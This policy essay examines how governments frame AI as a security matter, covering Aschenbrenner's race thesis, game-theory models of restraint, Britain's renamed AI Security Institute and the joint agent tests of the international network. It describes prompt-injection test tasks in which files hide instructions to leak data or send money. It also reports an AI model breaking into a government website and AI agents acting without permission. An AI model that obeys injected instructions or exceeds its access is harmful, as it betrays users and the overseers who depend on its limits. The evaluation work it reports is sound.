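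American nuclear weapons might deter an attack, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival could prefer a limited cyber or conventional strike to permanent inferiority. This is plausible only if the rival's leaders believe in superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect many politicians to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief would lower the risk of war, but they would also see little reason for caution in their own countries' laboratories.

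### Guarding the weights and testing the models

The claim about model weights has the best support. RAND, a research organisation that works for the American government, studied what it would take to stop the most capable states from stealing them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that this may be impossible without government help, and Zelikow and colleagues rely on the same research. Aschenbrenner wanted extreme vetting, constant monitoring and guarded buildings. He also argued that a company's other precautions would mean little if a less careful government could steal the finished system.

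The state can help protect AI research without controlling it. An intelligence agency can, for example, vet a company's staff or warn it about spies. State control also doesn't guarantee secrecy. Katzke and Futerman note that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and that harsh security might drive away good scientists and gather the work in one place, where an enemy could bomb it. Imperfect security would still be useful if it delayed a thief by a year.

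They also describe a dilemma in which the rival keeps up if its spying works and may attack if it doesn't. This leaves out other options, since a rival shut out of American laboratories could also build its own systems or negotiate. Even so, tighter security might alarm a rival if it came with a declared plan to dominate that rival.

The case for government testing is also strong, within limits. To test whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester must know which answers are correct, and some of those are secret. Zelikow and colleagues add that companies lack intelligence about what hostile states are trying to build and would make little money from finding out.

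Agencies can't do this work alone because, according to the same paper, a handful of companies have most of the money, staff and expertise for testing AI products. Secret testing also keeps results from outside researchers. The widening circles are meant to reduce this problem by passing general guidance outwards while keeping dangerous details inside, but that depends on officials being willing to release what they have classified.

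Zelikow and colleagues propose stricter treatment for models with openly published weights. By default, developers would not release a frontier model's weights until an independent party had tested it, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards and users can remove the safeguards. This would reduce openness for a specific and defensible reason, which applies whether or not China is ahead.

### Alignment as secret work

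Neither of these arguments applies to alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Knowing how a bomb works doesn't help anyone tell whether a model is deceiving its developers. People with the relevant skills mostly work in companies, universities and non-profit testing groups, so putting them under security agencies would need a different justification.

Aschenbrenner's better argument is that a laboratory that stops to fix a safety problem may fall behind one that doesn't, whereas a government could make them all stop together. He also imagined a crisis in which safety tests gave unclear results just as intelligence reports showed that China had stolen the model's weights. Someone would have to decide within days whether to delay the next training run by three months, and he thought ordinary regulation would be too slow. He admitted he was not confident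 that a government project would cope well.

A law could force competing companies to pause without making their research secret. The crisis he described is a reason to give someone emergency powers, but it doesn't justify conducting years of earlier research in secret. Secrecy has some justification when an alignment method would also make systems more powerful, but it usually means fewer people look for mistakes. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to take time and money away from safety research. A government that depends on finishing first for its security is also badly placed to judge whether its own system is safe.

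Secrecy would also weaken control over the people in charge. Aschenbrenner didn't want a company's chief executive to command the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal, and he trusted American institutions more because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the state. Katzke and Futerman reply that whoever controlled superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

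His own essay supports Katzke and Futerman's argument. It warns that perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would end the risk of a coup or rebellion against a dictator with superintelligence. An American president with the same machines would no longer depend on generals who might refuse orders. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the system itself would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders. Working out those principles is partly a political task, and they doubt that a fast, secret project would leave room for it.

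### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of two years rather than two months could easily be decisive for safety. A two-year lead would let the Americans stop for six months at a dangerous moment or give a large share of their computing power to alignment research, whereas with only two months they would have to rush on to avoid being overtaken.

Leads in AI may not last that long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford University figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. These figures don't measure how many months China was behind, or include systems that either country's companies had not released. But Aschenbrenner also thought China could catch up, by building power stations faster and stealing American methods.

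A lead is useful for safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's argument that a few months can decide a war. If he is right, a government that stops for six months may not survive, and fear of the rival would be strongest just when safety required a pause. Aschenbrenner left the decision to the chain of command, and his plan does not oblige anyone to stop. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has announced its intention to dominate AI but shown little concern about alignment.

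His defenders can fairly say that if China will race regardless of what the United States does, some lead is better than none. But a visible American project might persuade Chinese leaders to start one of their own, which could shrink that lead.

### Bargaining from strength

Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that feared superintelligence would also see that falling behind could be permanent, so each would be tempted to break the agreement and race ahead. He thought American strength was the only thing that had limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

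The nuclear record only partly supports his argument, since the Soviet Union also wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and it refused American terms in 1946, when the United States was strongest. A defender might reply that superintelligence would give the leader far more power than a few early bombs gave Truman. The rival would then risk more by refusing terms, but it would also be more anxious to stop the project before it succeeded.

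In their Hoover paper, Zelikow and colleagues are also cautious about treaties, partly because companies rather than governments control the technology. But they would settle matters among allies while keeping a place for China in wider discussions, and they don't conclude that rivals must submit first.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner is too pessimistic about cooperation and too optimistic that AGI would not lead to nuclear war. This criticism is fair, because he doesn't trust China to keep a treaty but seems to expect China to do nothing while it loses its nuclear deterrent. The paper also says that he didn't properly consider a pause in AI development.

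Katzke and Futerman think an agreement is possible because each side would want to keep it as long as the other did. Satellites could detect the data centres that superintelligence would require, and auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide further checks. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, since a project on that scale would look different from ordinary AI work and could stay separate from military systems.

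They are probably too hopeful about that, because the size of a data centre, like a count of chips, doesn't show what its owners are training. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. A treaty based on watching data centres might therefore last years rather than decades, although a few years could still be valuable.

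### How security becomes competitiveness

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could spread fear and discourage cooperation even if nobody was yet racing. In later work that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh blames the story that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely on "US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were racing, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They also see signs that Washington isn't racing consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

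Abiri's account of China is less reassuring. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. Two years earlier, China had dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, though it kept strict content rules and security assessments. The two accounts are compatible if Chinese leaders want to lead in AI without trying to build superintelligence first. Outsiders cannot be confident of this, because the Chinese government makes policy in private.

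Abiri's main subject is what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. Some of his evidence comes from comments that companies sent to the US government in March 2025, when it was preparing an AI Action Plan:

- OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It said that state laws on AI could burden companies, harm competitiveness and undermine national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.
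- Google described a global competition that policy would decide. It asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, in the name of national security and innovation.
- Anthropic supported the aim of strengthening American dominance and asked the government to develop the ability to assess any powerful AI system quickly. It also warned that developers might move abroad if they could not get enough energy.
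- Amazon said that technological dynamism and open markets would best serve economic and national security.

These comments move from security to competitiveness. A company begins with the danger that an enemy will use AI, concludes that America must stay ahead, and then treats a domestic law as a threat to the nation. The last step doesn't follow from the first, because safety testing required by a state law might delay a company but might also reveal that its model could help the enemy.

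The comments make different requests, however. The government testing that Anthropic calls for would address misuse directly, and so would OpenAI's proposal that agencies share classified information about threats. Overriding state laws would remove a form of outside oversight, and its effect on safety would depend on what replaced that oversight. Abiri classes all of these requests as the same rhetoric, which obscures the difference in how they would affect safety.

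It is also hard to know how much the companies were telling the government what it wanted to hear, because President Trump had already ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Abiri quotes a few large companies and doesn't count how often the argument appeared across all the comments. The argument is older than the security framing of AI, which gave companies a new use for it. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument doesn't always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned of losing to China, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

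### A race between two states

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on whether governments believe in the danger. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3, and if both hold back, each gets 6. Each state does better by racing, whether it expects its rival to hold back (10 instead of 6) or to race (3 instead of 0). Both therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

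Now suppose that any race, by one state or both, carries a probability *p* of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 20. This risk lowers both states' expected payoffs by 20*p* in every outcome with a race.

| What the states do | No chance of disaster | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one races | Racer 10, other 0 | Racer 4, other −6 |
| Both race | 3 each | −3 each |
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |

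A state that races while the other holds back now gets 10 − 20*p*. When *p* is above 0.2, this is less than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint, so holding back is the best reply to restraint. But racing is still the best reply to racing, because a state that holds back suffers the disaster too and gets nothing in return. The game now has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

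Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and believe it describes superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. They conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold is low because of the payoffs they chose. In the game above, a state needs to be at least 60 per cent sure of the other's restraint when *p* is 0.3, and about 33 per cent sure when *p* is 0.5.

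The game assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster by more than 15 percentage points, holding back would be better even if the rival raced. People who think haste is the main danger could therefore favour restraint by one side alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

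Restraint requires both governments to believe in the danger. If one puts *p* at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, the doubter will race whatever it expects the other to do, and the worried government will race as well once it realises this. Scientific exchanges that bring their estimates closer can therefore matter even before any talks about inspections. Describing a race as inevitable makes restraint less likely, because it lowers each side's confidence that the other will hold back.

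A shared belief that superintelligence is dangerous makes an agreement possible, but each side still needs assurance that the other is keeping it. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers the resulting Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, despite taking the danger seriously. If inspections reduced the chance of China building to 5 per cent, the American government would decide not to build, even if it considered the technology just as dangerous as before.

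## Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Unlike the programmes that Aschenbrenner and the Hoover group imagined, Britain's AI Safety Institute already existed as a government body that tested frontier models. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said its work would stay the same. That claim can be checked against its budget, research and publications since then.

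### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, days after the Paris AI summit. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute's other partners would include the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

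Although the renamed institute's work excludes bias and freedom of speech, Kyle said the work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, partly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had published the weights.

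Kyle's statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), contained all three claims that people make when they call AI a security matter. Most of it concerned misuse, the only one of the three that came with a new team. He also cited a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that danger might come "from the models themselves", and he ended by calling on democracies to maintain their leadership in AI.

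Kyle's statement and press release also differ on whether dropping bias was a change. The statement said that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or discrimination, as if it never had, while the press release said that it would not centre on them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's description of the new body, included both safety and security in its scope. Hogarth was therefore right that security was not new, but the founding remit was wider than security.

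Critics noticed the difference at once. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported comments from people who thought security covered only part of safety. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* presented the change as a move towards business and American policy. That interpretation fits the timing, and the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day, but it is harder to reconcile with Britain's later spending on testing American companies' models.

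### Money, staff and the research agenda

The institute has grown under its new name. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). The department's research budget for the four years from 2026 includes £240 million for the institute, an average of £60 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts the annual figure at about £66 million and says the equivalent American agency gets $10 million.

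In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, half as much again as the earlier total. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that ministers justified the wider package by citing cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. The chancellor, John Healey, announced the money after calling national security the first duty of any government, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

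Supporters of a security label can cite the institute's £120 million as evidence that the label protects safety work from spending cuts. The money was part of at least £415 million for AI security, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, which represents technology companies, and a treasury already paying for cyber defence can easily add a related item. But recent events also strengthened the case for spending. An OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website, and two days before the announcement organisations around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a common programming language. Ministers would probably have listened to a safety institute too. techUK had also asked for more money for the institute because of its expertise and international influence.

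The research agenda stayed broader than Kyle's speech suggested. A May 2025 summary by techUK (2025) included work on keeping AI under human control, large-scale disruption to society and the manipulation of opinion. That October, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, named cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems" as part of the remit (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Her list left out persuasion, but the institute studied it and published the results in the journal *Science*.

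Alignment research also continued after the change of name. In a June 2026 debate in the House of Lords, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government's spokesperson said that the institute was looking closely at alignment and that ministers supported this work "in particular". The funding figures don't show how large a share alignment gets, or whether it kept its place relative to misuse. The £240 million is a single figure that does not separate alignment from weapons testing. A £5 million fund, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on both misuse and the failure of critical systems.

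The evidence on loss of control is better. In November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published the next day. According to a summary by Inc. Russia (2026), they warned that companies' use of AI to build the next generation of AI could greatly speed up progress as early as 2027, and that nobody had reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control much more powerful systems.

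The directors also worried about a more gradual process, in which AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to let other AI systems do the checking, and mistakes those systems miss could affect later models. De Zoete and Burnikell admitted they did not know when or how much progress would speed up, and that many of their figures came from the developers. They planned to propose voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, managing risks and disclosing how far companies had automated their research.

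Even with "security" in its name, the institute told the prime minister about a danger that does not require a foreign enemy. This was probably easier in Britain than it would be in the United States, because the companies whose research worried the directors were American.

### What the institute has published

The institute has so far continued to publish, despite fears that a security institute would stop. In December 2025 it released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) noted that the results were aggregated. They therefore gave a better picture of how quickly the field was advancing than of what any one model could do.

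In 2026 the AI Security Institute published a comparison of the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The finding matters to anyone estimating how long restrictions on a closed model will keep others from getting similar abilities.

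On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network that took five months to build. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quoted the institute as saying that the models had also done original security research on their own, which it had not seen before. The institute described the results as a lower bound.

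The results of this work became public even though the NCSC took part in it. The NCSC helped review the network's security design, and one of its senior officials published a post urging organisations to reconsider their risks, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute also published reasons to be cautious about its headline result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended. These disclosures gave outside experts enough information to judge how much the result meant for real companies.

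Published tests can't show how much the institute tells only ministers and security agencies. This private reporting could have grown without anyone outside government noticing, particularly on biological weapons, where publishing detailed results could be dangerous. But the institute also shares its methods. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that several other national institutes use Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models. Kyle promised in 2025 to share research with allies, and much of it has been available to everyone.

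### Access to American models

The security label brought the institute money and new partners but no legal powers. The British government says that the institute's standing with developers gives it early access to their models, but companies can withdraw that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and would need legislation to get it. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 about binding regulatory powers, Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

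In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Washington reportedly wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners. Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of its Mythos model from the institute, without giving a reason.

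Access resumed after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. During those 17 days, Britain's security credentials did not exempt it from another country's security review. The institute could still test Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can download them, but its access was least certain for the closed American models it most wanted to examine.

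The security label did not make Britain less willing to work with other countries either. In the same week as the American request, Burnham promoted the institute at the United Nations and called for a single set of global principles for AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Burnham later promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In this dispute, both governments treated AI as a security matter but disagreed about whether other countries should help manage it.

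### Closeness to defence and to industry

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more concerned about the partnership with the defence laboratory than about the new name. In a statement on the change, Khlaaf (2025) took it as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that such systems have weaknesses that hackers can exploit, and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility of the AI Security Institute investigating these risks. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would approve systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

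Her point about industry has held up well. The institute relies on developers' goodwill for access and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it might need to criticise. That gives its staff a reason to be tactful, but they haven't always been. In the letter to Burnham, they complained that companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers meet their own safety limits. A legal right of access would do more for independence than ending the partnerships, which also provide information the institute could not otherwise get.

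There is less evidence on defence. The institute's public tests cover general-purpose models, so they reveal little about any advice it gives the armed forces. Kyle proposed a much larger change at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. In July 2025 he wrote to suggest that it shift its focus to national security, defence and "sovereign capability". Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records a question in the Lords about what this would mean for the Turing institute's other AI research. Ministers can reasonably give one institute a narrow job if others cover the remaining risks, but that is harder to justify when they push several institutes in the same direction.

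### The harms left outside

A practical argument for leaving bias out is that the institute has a limited number of specialists, who may not study any harm well if they try to cover them all. Regulators already enforce equality law against employers and lenders that discriminate.

The institute can examine some models before release, which ordinary regulators generally can't do. When ministers exclude a harm from the institute's work, they usually leave it to regulators that act after release. Bias in a general-purpose model may then affect many people before anyone in government looks for it.

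The institute also has no power to block a release. In the Commons in May 2026, the MP Anneliese Dodds said that its testing before release had not prevented Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. A wider remit alone would not have stopped Grok. Dodds wanted mandatory checks. The government has since pointed to ordinary laws, including a ban on AI "nudification" apps and measures to bring chatbots under online safety rules.

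The 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents act without permission. An agent that breaks into a government website is a loss-of-control problem, but it looks enough like a cyber-attack for a security budget to cover it. Manipulation of public opinion stayed on the institute's research agenda, perhaps for a similar reason, since it can threaten elections and trust in government. Discrimination has no such obvious link to state security, and ministers left it to other programmes.

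## The network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits

Britain's institute does some of its work with similar bodies abroad, through a network that nine countries and the European Union launched in 2024. The network grew out of a series of government summits on AI. Both the network and the summits originally had "safety" in their names but later dropped the word.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

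Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed the closing statement. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, expresses concern about deliberate misuse, especially in cyber security and biotechnology, and about systems that people might fail to control. It describes many of these risks as international by nature and doesn't mention national security. Growth and development were also on the agenda from the start, as the declaration supports helping developing countries build up their AI capacity and favours regulation that leaves room for innovation.

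At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group made more specific plans. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union said they wanted to build a network "among key partners" for AI safety research. They promised openness and transparency, along with "appropriate research security practices". The group did not include China or any developing country.

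China was left out while Joe Biden was president and everyone still called the work "safety", so the change of language in 2025 can't have caused its exclusion. The governments gave no reason in the statement for their choice of partners. Rivalry with China is a likely reason, but the plan also centred on governments that were setting up their own institutes.

### The launch in San Francisco

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) described Germany and Italy as potential members because they had signed the Seoul statement, but they did not join at the start. Kenya joined although it had not signed the statement.

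In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, develop common methods for testing it and interpreting the results, and help other countries that wanted to take part. Members would share results from their domestic tests only "as appropriate".

Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fake images used for fraud or abuse. The pledges listed in a fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency, add up to that total only if South Korea's four-year pledge is counted for a single year. The largest was $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency, for AI work in its partner countries, only part of which was research on fake content. None of the pledges created a common budget for the network.

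The same American fact sheet announced a domestic task force in which defence, intelligence and other agencies would test AI models for national-security risks. Its aims included keeping the American lead in AI and stopping adversaries from misusing American technology. Biden's officials apparently saw no conflict between speaking of safety to allies and speaking of security and leadership at home.

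### Testing agents in nine languages

The network's most concrete work has been a series of joint tests. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first in 2024, using a model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. The network published its third and largest test at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The test examined AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Every member except the United States took part, though the testers used some code from the renamed American institute.

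*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testing worked. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to someone else. Other innocent tasks contained a trap, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage.

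The larger model, whose weights are private, passed an average of 46 per cent of tasks, with results from about 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. The smaller open-weight model averaged 23 per cent. In the network's previous test, which used ordinary conversation, the best pass rates were about 99 per cent. An agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing an innocent request or by being unable to use the tools, and about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English failed during execution. The testers ran each model only once in each language, so a difference of two percentage points represents about three tasks.

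The Farsi results show that a pass rate can be misleading. The smaller model's pass rate on sensitive information was eight points higher in Farsi than in English. Canadian testers read the transcripts and concluded that the model was no more careful in Farsi, only worse at following hidden instructions and using translated tools. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their ability in the language improved.

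Two other models acted as judges, and people marked the same transcripts separately. In 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, the models and the people disagreed about whether an agent had passed. When an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask the user a question, people counted it as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished the crime. The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both judges were stricter than people on the Mandarin results. The judges' marks were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

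The human markers disagreed with each other too. It was unclear, for example, whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without first anonymising it, and some markers judged doubtful cases that others declined to judge. The published figures don't always match either. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1 per cent in the Canadian chapter but 60 per cent in the French chapter.

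Britain led the other part of the exercise, on cyber security. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it tested two open models on hacking puzzles under different settings. Doubling the amount of text that a model could process barely improved its score. Software bugs affected between 13 and 40 per cent of failed tasks, so the scores may understate the models' ability. Seah and colleagues also contradict themselves about which model got worse when testers made its output more random.

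These problems are a good reason for institutes to test jointly, because if they never compared methods, they would publish scores that looked comparable but were not. The public learned much less about particular products from the exercise, since the testers did not name the models.

It also left most of the control with a few members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines what each institute did in the three published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, though the documents don't show whether either wanted to. National wealth therefore doesn't fully explain the division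 of roles. An institute that can't repeat a test has to trust the result, which limits its value as outside oversight.

### Two refusals in Paris

France called the next summit, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he wanted American AI to remain the world's standard, and he wanted AI to be free of ideological bias and to create jobs. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, criticised European technology laws and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its companies.

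Vance discussed national security in terms of foreign enemies. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for spying and propaganda, in a passage reproduced in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. The German broadcaster DW reported his warning that countries buying cheap technology from such governments would be chaining themselves to an "authoritarian master". He also said that not all safety concerns would "go out the window", which Hodges (2025) noted approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. But most of the speech framed AI as a matter of competitiveness.

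Sixty national governments, including China's, signed the summit's declaration, according to the Law Gazette. The United States and Britain refused. The American government gave no official reasons, so Vance's speech is the best guide to them. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and a fuller treatment of the challenge AI poses to national security.

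In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, was not convinced by the British explanation and said it was hard to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that its decision was linked to the American one, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the government's reasons in a letter and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber security.

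Ministers renamed the British institute three days after the refusal, which is consistent with their stated concern about security but also with a wish to please Washington. Taken at face value, though, the two allies' objections were nearly opposite, since Britain thought the declaration paid too little attention to security threats, while Vance thought governments were already too focused on AI's dangers.

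In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green criticised the summit but welcomed its move away from the earlier focus on AI safety.

### Prosperity, measurement and impact

At their 2025 summit in Alberta, the leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found that the statement never uses the word "safety". The leaders promised to help small businesses adopt AI and to meet AI's demand for electricity. Their main worries were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would be left out of the technological revolution. Two years earlier, the G7 had produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons or copy themselves. Kraus points out that the group's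 first statements on AI, from 2016 to 2018, were also mostly optimistic, so 2023 may have been the unusual year.

The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The ten members, including the United States, stayed the same.

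India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The network planned to meet there to compare lessons and try out its methods on practical uses of AI, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AISI.

### Why the word "safety" disappeared

Governments might have dropped the word "safety" because they now saw AI safety as a security matter, because they feared losing an AI race, or because the countries hosting the summits wanted economic development. If security were the main reason, the new texts should still include warnings about attackers. Britain's public position in Paris fits that explanation, but the G7 statement doesn't, since it omits deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological weapons, which are major concerns for security agencies. The network's new name doesn't contain "security" either. British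 ministers had added that word to their own institute's name ten months earlier, yet they presented the network's new name as a way to build trust in AI and encourage people to use it.

Fear of losing the AI race explains more. Vance expressed it throughout his speech, and the renamed American institute has orders to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. Kraus adds that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing policies on race and speech. Other governments therefore had a reason to avoid the phrase when they wanted American agreement. This may be why the network changed its name, although the official announcement doesn't give this reason.

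The change began before the Trump administration. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose AI models, which France had proposed about 18 months earlier. Kraus connects this reversal to Mistral, a French AI company. One of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the cost of complying with the rules could kill the company. France also began planning the Paris summit well before Trump's election. Protecting its industry was reason enough for France to change its position, even if it did not believe that its survival depended on beating China.

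The name of the New Delhi summit suggests that India also wanted to discuss benefits, but a title is weak evidence. Governments agreed to build a network of safety institutes at the Seoul summit, even though its title did not include "safety". An interest in development also does not have to come at the expense of safety. The Bletchley declaration covered both, and Kenya used its place in the joint tests to add tasks on phishing and impersonation. Competition and the interests of national industries explain most of the change, and security framing explains much less of it outside Britain.

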